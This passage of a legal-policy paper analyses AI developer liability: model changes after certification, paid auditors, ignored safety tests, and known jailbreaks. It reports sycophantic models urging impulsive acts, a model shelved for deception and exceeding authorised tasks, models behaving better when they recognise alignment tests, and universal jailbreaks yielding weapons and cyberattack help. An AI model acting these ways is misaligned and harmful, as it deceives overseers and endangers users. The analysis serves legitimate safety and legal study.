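An honest developer can still end up with a certificate that does not match its product. Suppose, in a variation on the woman's case, that a certifier tested the chatbot in March. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with the user's messages, told it to ask which other medicines the user was taking. The chatbot did well and received its certificate. Three changes followed:

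- In April, the developer trained the model further so that it gave shorter answers.
- In May, the developer added a tool for searching the web.
- In June, a pharmacy chain put the chatbot into its own app, with a new system prompt telling it to answer directly and not ask questions.

In July the woman used the app, which gave her a dose without asking about the cold remedy. The certificate was still in force, but the certifier had never tested the combination that injured her.

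Drug law rarely has to deal with products that change after approval. Taylor observed that the FDA's conclusion at the time a company distributes a drug stays fixed for that batch. The pills also stay the same, whereas a developer can alter a hosted chatbot overnight.

Whether a certificate survives a change to the model should depend on whether the change could plausibly affect the risk that the certifier assessed. Voiding the certificate after any change would be a simple rule, but developers often update their models to fix safety faults, and they might delay a repair if they would lose their legal protection by making it. But if the certificate survived every change until it expired, a developer could get a cautious chatbot certified and then remove the features that made it cautious.

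Moving the chatbot to new servers would not normally change its answers about dosing. The April training might, because a model that learns to be brief may stop asking useful questions. Web search could help the chatbot find the right dose or lead it to a bad source. The pharmacy's system prompt is the clearest case because it removed the precaution that the chatbot had during the test. After changes like the last three, the certificate should not support a presumption about dosing until someone has repeated the certifier's dosing tests on the changed chatbot and the results still meet the standard.

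The bills only partly address updates to certified models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) shows that the March 2025 version of SB 813 required each certifier's plan to set "technical thresholds for updates requiring renewed certification". The Ohio General Assembly's bill requires certifiers to propose rules for disclosing risks that result from fine-tuning or modifying a verified model, but it does not specify when a modified model no longer counts as the one the certifier verified.

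In Ohio, the woman's lawyers could use the April training in two ways. They could argue that the developer failed to disclose a material change in the model's risks, but they would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Or they could argue that nobody had verified the model that injured her, so the presumption never arose. The second argument is much better for her, because a party relying on a presumption normally has to prove the fact that triggers it. The developer would have to show that the July model was the same as the one the certifier had tested in every way that mattered.

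Ohio's bill does not make clear whether the presumption would protect the pharmacy if only the model behind its app was verified. The bill defines a model and an application separately, then applies the presumption if "the artificial intelligence model or artificial intelligence application in question" was verified. The pharmacy would say that its app used a verified model. The woman would reply that the app injured her and that nobody had verified it. Her reading makes more sense when the danger came from the app's own instructions, but the drafters should have settled the point.

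To prove that the versions match, the developer would need more than a product name, because companies often keep the same name through many updates. The most useful records would be:

- a digital fingerprint of the model's files, taken when the certifier tested them, which would differ if anyone later altered the files;
- logs showing which version answered the woman's question;
- dated copies of the system prompt, safety filters, tools and settings used in the test and in her conversation;
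- the developer's change log and the results of any tests it repeated after each change.

The developer or the pharmacy would hold nearly all of these records, which is another reason to require the party claiming the presumption to prove the match. Ohio's bill does not require either company to keep them. If the records no longer existed, a court should hold that the developer had not established the presumption. Even with a perfect match, the model might behave differently in use than it did in testing, because some models can recognise a test.

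A certificate can also cover the right version of a product but not the way it was used. The FDA cleared AcroMed's screws for arms and legs, so the clearance would have been weak evidence of their safety in spines even if AcroMed had been honest. At least a surgeon decided whether the new use of the screws was sensible. A person who asks a general-purpose chatbot about medicines usually has no expert to make that judgment, and may not know that the certifier tested the chatbot only for writing code.

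### Auditors whom developers choose and pay

A certifier can receive full information about the right version and still reach the wrong conclusion because it wants to please its client. The best evidence of this comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system there, each plant chose and paid the private auditor that measured its pollution.

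The researchers had independent teams repeat the measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 per cent.

For about half of the plants, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because most of the changes were introduced together, we cannot tell from the experiment how much each one contributed.

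Clean reports in Gujarat were also weak evidence that a plant was within the limit. Suppose, generously, that every plant the auditors reported for breaking the limit had really done so. Then of every 100 plants, 93 got a clean report, and 52 of those were over the limit. A clean report therefore lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit only from 59 to 56 per cent. Its likelihood ratio was about 0.88, almost the same as the lax certifier's in the earlier invented example.

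AI certifiers may do better, because some will want a reputation for strictness and a state can take away a certifier's licence or designation. But measuring soot is much simpler than deciding whether a chatbot is safe, and a standard that calls for judgement leaves more room for a certifier that wants to be lenient.

California's new law bans payments that depend on the result, and it also addresses these problems in other ways. According to the text that GovBuddy reproduces, the law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts of interest, employs people with enough technical expertise and is free from the control of the company it assesses. An IVO may charge that company reasonable market rates. The agency must also write suspension procedures that take account of conflicts of interest, poor documentation and misleading audit reports.

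These rules are stricter than those in the March 2025 version, which relied on certifiers to audit their own independence. But they still let the developer choose its certifier and pay it directly, as the plants in Gujarat did. The law does not provide for random assignment, a central fund or repeat tests by someone else. Repeat tests might be the easiest of these to add, since a second team could put the same questions to the same version of a model at fairly low cost.

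In California, evidence of bias or incompetence would affect how much weight the jury gave the audit. The woman's lawyers could ask what share of the certifier's income came from the developer, how many applicants it had failed, and whether it had softened a draft report after the developer complained. To assess the certifier's competence, they could ask whether it had run its own tests or relied on the developer's, and whether a pharmacist had checked the dosing answers.

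In Ohio, the same evidence might not help her. The bill requires the attorney general to check a certifier's independence before licensing it and to revoke the licence if a material change compromises that independence. But every ground for rebutting the presumption concerns the defendant's conduct. If a licensed certifier passed the chatbot carelessly, or to keep a good customer, and the developer had done nothing improper to encourage it, the presumption would stand. A legislature could fix this by applying the presumption only if the developer proves that the certifier was independent of it and competent to assess the risk in question.

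## Ignored safety evaluations

A developer can hold an honest certificate from a strict certifier and still be careless if its staff found a danger and nobody dealt with it. The best document for the woman with liver failure is the developer's internal test of 500 dosing questions. Her lawyers will say the company ignored the test. The developer's lawyers will reply that the company considered the result, doubted it, or never heard about it.

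### What counts as ignoring a result

A developer ignores an evaluation when:

- the result reaches someone with the power to act on it, for example by delaying the release or paying for a fix;
- the result bears on the risk that later injures the plaintiff;
- no reasoned response follows, so nobody reduces the risk, investigates it or gives a reason for accepting it.

The dosing test is clearly relevant to the woman's injury because the chatbot made the same mistake in the test and in its answer to her. It is less clear who saw the test. If the engineer's proposal went to a manager who had the authority to approve the drug database but never replied, the developer ignored the test. If the proposal sat in a list of suggestions that no manager read, the company's fault was failing to pass on bad news.

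These situations prove different kinds of knowledge. A company has actual knowledge of a danger if it knew about it, and constructive knowledge if it did not know but a careful company would have. Negligence law often treats the two alike. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* discusses *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a diet drug case in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug with "actual or constructive knowledge" that nobody should use it.

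| What happened | What it proves | What the jury still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ignored the result | Actual knowledge | Whether a careful developer would have acted |
| The developer weighed the result and accepted the risk | Actual knowledge | Whether its reasons were good enough |
| The developer disputed the result on good grounds | Knowledge of the result, but perhaps not of a real danger | Whether it should have tested again |
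| Staff never escalated the result | Constructive knowledge, and often actual knowledge | Whether a careful company would have passed it on and acted |
| Nobody ran the test | Constructive knowledge if a careful developer would have run it, otherwise neither | What the test would have found |

Test results that staff never escalated are mixed evidence. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in doing their jobs, so a test that never left the engineering team may count as something the developer knew. Punitive damages are harder to win on that basis. California requires fault by an officer, director or managing agent, and an engineer's unread proposal would not prove that.

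A developer that considers a test result may still make the wrong decision about it. Suppose a manager had considered the drug database, found that it slowed every reply and left out many cold remedies, and chosen to add a warning to the chatbot's answers instead. A jury could find the warning inadequate, but it could not fairly find that the developer ignored the test.

Good grounds for disputing a result must concern the result itself. Suppose a pharmacist on the staff had reread the 60 bad answers and found that in 45 of them the chatbot told the user to compare the two labels, which the automated scoring had missed. The developer could then reasonably have put the error rate at 3 per cent instead of 12. A manager who only called the questions unrealistic and dropped the matter would not have had good grounds for disputing the result.

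Whether a developer ignored a safety test or never ran one could decide a case under Ohio's AI bill if the plaintiff has to prove recklessness. Recklessness generally requires that the defendant knew of the risk or of facts that made it obvious. A developer that ignored a test's results had that knowledge, but one that never ran the test usually didn't.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes with unusual candour how the company approved the update.

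OpenAI's formal evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway, which it later described as "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

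The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user ratings over its testers. That is a fair criticism of the decision, but OpenAI did not ignore the testers. Their comments reached the people who decided on the launch, who had a reason for going ahead. The comments were also vague. The testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

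OpenAI is more open to challenge for launching the GPT-4o update without an evaluation that measured sycophancy. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy in the model for a while, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. The A/B test could not replace such an evaluation, because people often like flattery and a sycophantic model may score as well with users as a good one, or better. Anyone the update injured could argue from constructive knowledge that a careful developer would have measured a risk it was already discussing.

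The number of users strengthens the argument. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put it at 500 million a week. If the update had seriously harmed only one user in a million, that would have been 500 people in a week. The alternative was to delay a minor update while someone looked into the testers' unease.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had used its evaluations of hallucination (confident false statements by a model) and deception mostly to track progress, not to block a launch. This matters for cases like the woman's because, if no score can stop a release, a bad result can reach senior staff without anyone having to make a decision about it. OpenAI promised to treat such problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. Plaintiffs could use that promise against OpenAI if it now launched a model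 despite similar objections.

### What the chatbot lawsuits allege

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. According to Ramakrishnan's summary, they allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by a day, "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week" and overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed over the death of another ChatGPT user, makes the same allegation and adds that an employee later admitted that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the launch was safe. In a third case, First County Bank alleges that Microsoft knew about the shortened testing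 but still approved the release through a joint safety board.

Even if all of this is true, it describes tests that OpenAI cut short, not a bad result that it ignored. It would prove that Altman knew the safety staff wanted more time, but not that he knew the model was dangerous to a vulnerable teenager. The families would still have to show what longer testing would have found.

Many other complaints against OpenAI contain similar allegations, but their number adds little evidence because the same lawyers appear in several of the cases and lawyers often borrow from other complaints. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that when eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, their suits had the same counsel and large identical passages.

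In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI says it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release and that the model passed what it calls state-of-the-art tests on users' mental health. OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

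How much the passing score helps OpenAI depends on what the tests covered. A model may respond well to a single message about suicide and badly after months of conversation. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. OpenAI did not say in the post when it learned this, and the families would need to show that it knew, or should have known, before Raine's death.

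The Raines also allege in their complaint that OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90 per cent confidence, yet nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. Such flags can be stronger evidence than an evaluation because they concern the person who was harmed. But an automated flag that no employee sees doesn't warn anyone who could act on it. The families' better argument is that OpenAI decided in advance how its system would respond to a flag. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that the company blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, which would mean that blocking was technically possible.

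Sometimes a human reviewer sees the flag. Edelson (2026), a law firm that represents plaintiffs including the Raines, mentions a user whose account a reviewer restored after a warning about weapons. The developer would then have to explain the reviewer's reasons. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in a different suit, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument is much stronger if nothing in the conversations had set off a warning.

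These cases are still at a fairly early stage. The San Francisco court is handling *Raine* and similar suits together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The coordinated proceeding included 33 lawsuits by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

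The accounts of rushed testing are best treated as allegations. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, but that ruling had little to do with testing. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the order concerned whether the federal case should wait for a related one in state court. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the earlier case about a role-playing chatbot, settled before the court reached the merits. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, published around the start of 2026, reports that the court in *Raine* had not yet resolved duty, defect or causation.

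### The Pinto's crash tests

Courts have much more experience with internal tests of cars. In May 1972, a new Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles an hour. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lily Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

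Ford had crash-tested prototypes and production Pintos before the accident. In tests at about 21 miles an hour, the fuel tank moved forward, punctured and leaked. Cars with modifications such as a rubber bladder inside the tank did better, and several fixes cost less than $10 a car. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash-testing programme, testified that senior managers knew the tank was vulnerable and went ahead to save money. A 1971 company report recommended delaying two of the protections until 1976, which would save $20.9 million.

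This evidence proved that Ford knew of the danger and could have reduced it cheaply, but not that Ford ignored the tests. Ford's managers weighed the results and accepted the risk, and the jury thought their reasons were bad enough to deserve punishment. Likewise, recording the reasons for releasing a flawed model protects an AI developer only if those reasons are good.

The most famous Pinto document proves much less than people often think. It compared $137 million in costs with $49.5 million in benefits, valuing each life saved at $200,000. Gary Schwartz's *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) explains that Ford prepared it for federal regulators and that it concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, for cars and light trucks across the American auto industry, rather than rear-end crashes in Pintos. The trial judge did not let the *Grimshaw* jury see it. A plaintiff's lawyer who finds an alarming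 slide in an AI developer's files should check which model and which risk it concerned.

### Whether the developer could have waited

A plaintiff who proves that the developer knew of a problem must still show that a careful developer would have acted on it. In *Lance* the court said the necessary response might range from a warning or a stronger warning to taking the product off the market. For the dosing errors, the developer would not have needed to withdraw the whole chatbot, because it could have added a warning, linked the chatbot to the drug database or made it refuse questions about combining medicines.

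Some faults are harder to isolate, and the only safe response may be to delay the model. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users authorised. Developers may say that competition makes delay impractical, but OpenAI's decision weakens that argument.

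OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a leading developer can hold back a finished model because of a test result, but weaker evidence that other developers must do so. One company's choice is not an industry custom, and OpenAI may have been more careful than the law requires. The tests also concerned deception and unauthorised actions, which could affect almost anything the model did, whereas a 12 per cent error rate on one kind of medical question would not justify the same response.

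Knowing about a safer alternative does not always create a duty to offer it. The California Supreme Court held in the *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* that drug makers have no duty to bring allegedly safer drugs to market more quickly. The patients had not claimed that the drug they took was defective. Law360's *How Calif. Ruling Defines Drug Cos.' R&D Responsibilities* reports that lawyers at King & Spalding think the ruling helps drug companies but does not give blanket immunity to every early development decision. The woman's lawyers should therefore argue that the chatbot she used needed a repair. If they argued only that the developer had a better model in its laboratory, the developer would probably cite *Gilead*.

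### How far a test result can be trusted

A Pinto's tank that leaked in a crash at 21 miles an hour was very likely to leak at 30. An AI evaluation is usually less direct evidence of injury. The dosing test measured how often the chatbot gave a bad answer, but most bad answers hurt nobody, because some people read the label and many take only one or two doses. In the earlier calculation, one dosing question in two million led to a serious liver injury. A developer that knew only the 12 per cent figure did not know how many people would be hurt, although it had good reason to find out.

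With 60 bad answers out of 500, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 15 per cent, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the whole result. The choice of questions could matter more, since a team looking for weaknesses may have written unusually hard ones.

Large developers also run so many tests that some will raise false alarms. If a company runs 2,000 evaluations of a safe model and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a problem, it can expect 100 false alarms. After an injury, the plaintiff's lawyers can search for the one that resembles what happened. Jurors should hear how many other alarms there were and how staff normally sorted them. A developer with a sensible sorting method may have ranked a true warning near the bottom through bad luck, but a developer with no method can't use the number of alarms as an excuse.

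Good evaluation results can mislead too. The GPT-4o update passed its evaluations because none of them measured the fault. A model may also behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

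A safety test can become almost uninformative if unsafe models recognise it and behave well. Suppose 98 per cent of safe models pass a test, but only 20 per cent of unsafe ones do. The likelihood ratio for a pass is about 0.2, so if 20 per cent of models are unsafe, a pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe to about 5 per cent. Now suppose that unsafe models recognise the test 96 per cent of the time and always behave well when they do. They then pass 96.8 per cent of the time, which raises the likelihood ratio to 0.99. A model that passes now has a 19.8 per cent chance of being unsafe, compared with 20 per cent before the test.

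A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, so suspicion alone does not invalidate a result. A chatbot that overlooks the acetaminophen in a cold remedy does so by mistake, and recognising the test would probably not make its answers much better. Recognition matters much more in tests for deception or willingness to break rules. A developer that relies on a clean result from such a test should show that it checked whether the model recognised the test.

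Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, is a weak reason for a developer to dismiss a bad result. A model that misbehaves when it suspects a test may well behave worse when it doesn't. The exception is a model that misbehaves because it treats an obviously artificial scenario as a game, and further tests with realistic tasks could check for that.

### Whether liability discourages testing

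If ignored test results help plaintiffs win, developers may run fewer tests. Ramakrishnan warns that a company that looks for risks creates records that can help plaintiffs prove causation and show that it knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Regulators can demand tests or reports from the makers of cars and chemicals. Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers face no comparable regime and therefore have more reason not to look for risks.

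Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a chatbot has the dosing fault. A test costs $100,000, the database link costs $1 million, and the fault would cause $5 million in injuries if left unfixed. The injured users have a 20 per cent chance of winning if there is no test on record, and a 90 per cent chance if the developer ignored a bad result.

| What the developer does | Its expected cost |
|---|---|
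| Does not test | $200,000 |
| Tests, and fixes the fault if there is one | $300,000 |
| Tests, and ignores the result | $1,000,000 |

The developer saves $100,000 by not testing, although the untested chatbot causes an expected $1 million in injuries. Making it easier for plaintiffs to use ignored tests as evidence would not lead the developer to test, because it can avoid that liability by not testing.

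One remedy is to hold developers liable for not running tests they should have run. In this example, testing becomes the better choice for the developer once injured users have more than a 30 per cent chance of winning without a test on record. Negligence law already allows this through constructive knowledge, but courts would need to set some limit, since nobody can test a chatbot for everything. They could limit liability to risks that a careful developer had reason to suspect. Millions of people ask chatbots about medicines, and labels on cold remedies already warn about acetaminophen, so a test for double doses would fall within that limit. If the developer had kept the old model, the plaintiff's lawyers could run the missing test themselves and show the jury what it would have found.

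A developer that avoids a test because it fears the result may be in an even worse position. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided learning the truth. An email advising staff not to test drug combinations "because we won't like the result" could make skipping the test nearly equivalent to knowing the result.

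The law could also protect developers that respond properly to bad results. A statute might provide that a bad result does not by itself rebut the presumption of reasonable care if, before the injury, someone with authority to stop or change the release wrote down what the test found, which fixes were available and why the company chose its response. The plaintiff could still argue that the reasons were poor. Stronger protection would be a mistake, because Ford too had reasons for delaying its safer fuel tanks, and a developer's lawyers could easily write a standard paragraph accepting every risk. Keeping test records secret from plaintiffs would remove developers' fear of testing, but it would also hide the cases in which companies knew and did nothing.

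The incentive not to test is weaker than the objection suggests, because developers need test results to defend themselves. OpenAI relies on them in its answer in *Raine*. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer responded to a claim about a model's dangerous misbehaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Every developer said it had taken reasonable precautions, which a company that had never tested its model would struggle to prove.

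Replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve the problem either. A developer would still fear evidence that its product caused harm, and proof that it knew of the danger could still lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability needs to be combined with regulation in which government bodies or neutral experts ensure that developers investigate risks properly. A certifier could do part of this by choosing the tests itself, so that the developer could not avoid learning about dosing errors by not testing for them, and by requiring a written response to each serious failure.

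## Known jailbreaks

The woman with liver failure used no jailbreak, but other people may be hurt because someone else used one. Suppose a researcher tells a developer about a jailbreak, and four months later a criminal uses it to get the developer's chatbot to help attack a hospital's computers. The systems fail during an operation, and a patient suffers brain damage. The patient's lawyers will say that the developer knew its safeguards did not work, and the developer will reply that nobody's safeguards work perfectly.

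### How often testers succeed

The developer's reply is true. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes tests in which the institute's experts posed as attackers and found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. In 2026 they found one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours, according to CybersecAsia. Testers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spent thousands of hours on the model before its release in June 2026 without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

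If nearly all models can be jailbroken, whether their developers were careful or careless, then the existence of a jailbreak is almost no evidence of carelessness, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The effort an attacker needs is better evidence. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to break the second, which required a new attack. Protection also varies by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, put the time needed at five hours for help with biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

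More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money the developer puts into them. If so, safeguards that fail in ten minutes probably reflect the developer's choices more than the limits of the technology.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) supports that view. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost over $14,000.

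A model can do well in one test and still be insecure. Five days later, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so the example did not come from a rival trying to discredit the leaderboard.

Low success rates can also mislead. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. A developer that bans suspicious accounts may stop an attacker before 50 tries, so jurors should hear about its monitoring as well as the success rate of attacks.

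### What makes a known jailbreak evidence of carelessness

The strength of the patient's case depends on details of the jailbreak and of the developer's response. The table gives invented examples.

| | Strong evidence of carelessness | Weak evidence of carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| How specific the notice was | A researcher sent the prompts and the model's answers | Somebody wrote online that the chatbot's safeguards were poor |
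| How severe the harm was | A novice got working help with an attack that was otherwise beyond them | The model repeated advice from a security textbook |
| How easily an ordinary user could repeat it | It worked at once for anyone who copied a public post | A specialist needed weeks and hundreds of failed attempts |
| How long the developer had | Four months | One night |
| Whether an effective fix existed | A new filter stopped nearly every version | Every filter failed once attackers changed a few words |
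| Whether competitors used the fix | Three of five rivals did | It existed only in a research paper |
| What the fix cost in wrongly refused requests | One harmless request in 100,000 | One in 20, including requests from hospital security staff |

Barton-Cooper's October 2025 email to xAI, the developer of Grok, is an example of specific notice. It reported a universal jailbreak and included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, among them redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. If somebody had later used that jailbreak to hurt people, xAI could hardly have claimed it had no warning, though it might have argued that nobody with authority read the email.

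Some developers make it difficult to give them specific notice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools and found that a user could label an answer unsafe but could not describe the technique behind it. A developer should not benefit from making notice difficult. In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the phone maker HTC of several security failings, including having no process for receiving researchers' reports of flaws. HTC settled, so no court ruled on the point, but the complaint supports treating a company as having notice of the flaws it would have learned about through a working reporting process.

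Severity is harder to judge, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that other models could do the same. Fortune (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the findings, denied that it was a jailbreak and said defenders needed these capabilities. Anthropic also warned that applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

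Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But its later tests, which found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, are relevant because a jailbreak matters more when it gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere.

In July Anthropic published a draft scale that rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. In one of its examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports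 that by November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed its own rating system.

A shared scale would help juries, but they should be cautious about a score that a developer gave its own model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to boast about withstanding attacks, so they have a reason to understate the severity of successful ones.

Anthropic's scale separates how hard a jailbreak is to discover from how hard it is to use, and courts should do the same. A technique that took an expert seven hours to invent may take a teenager one minute to copy. The developer should have considered what would happen if the expert published the technique or somebody else found it. FAR.AI reported that some of its successful attacks used components that a person could find in about 15 minutes in public forums and code repositories.

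A developer should have less time to respond to a more dangerous jailbreak. Anthropic announced Fable 5's return 18 days after the suspension, with a new classifier (a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests). That benchmark is useful but not typical, because Anthropic was under great pressure to finish and nobody could misuse the model in the meantime. Cybersecurity researchers have traditionally given companies a few months to fix a flaw before publishing it. A developer that keeps its model online for that long may need a temporary measure, such as a broader filter. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks. In the hospital case, four months without even a temporary measure would be hard to defend.

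Developers disagree about how fixable jailbreaks are. Anthropic said its new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, but Google has said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. FAR.AI has also published a minimum standard for safeguards that includes only defences already in use at other developers. That would be persuasive, though not conclusive, evidence in court that a developer should have used them. The developer could still show that a rival's filter would not work on its own model.

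Better filters often refuse more harmless requests. Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged more routine coding and debugging. In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) complains that restrictive models hamper teams responding to live attacks. Those teams could include a hospital's own defenders. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A developer that claims a fix was too restrictive should have figures for both.

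A developer may be able to loosen a broad filter over time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter and later rewrote its rules to let more harmless requests through. Anthropic explains that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The same approach could work after a jailbreak report, so a developer that rejected a permanent filter as too restrictive should explain why it didn't use one for a few weeks.

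### A $2 million fix

Invented figures show how these considerations fit into the Hand formula. Suppose a filter would cost the developer $2 million and would reduce the chance of an attack causing a $1 billion loss by half a percentage point. The saving in expected harm is

0.005 × $1 billion = $5 million

Since $5 million is more than $2 million, leaving out the filter would be negligent.

The estimate that the filter reduces the chance of disaster by half a percentage point is the weak part of the calculation, because nobody has good statistics on disasters that have never happened. The filter is worth its cost only if the reduction is more than 0.2 percentage points. If the developer's expert persuaded the jury that the reduction was only 0.1 points, the expected saving would be $1 million, half the filter's cost, and the developer would have been right not to build it.

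But uncertainty can also favour the precaution. Suppose the developer thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the filter would reduce the risk by only 0.05 points, and a 30 per cent chance that it would reduce it by a full point. The more likely reduction would save $500,000, which is far too little to justify the filter. But the probability-weighted average is 0.335 points, or $3.35 million, so a developer that considered only the more likely reduction would have been wrong to reject the filter.

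Wrong refusals increase the cost of the filter. If it blocked two million harmless requests, each worth $2 to the user, the lost value would be $4 million. That would bring the total burden to $6 million, more than the original $5 million saving. These losses count even though the users are not parties to the lawsuit. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because it better accounts for the benefits that risky activities bring to others.

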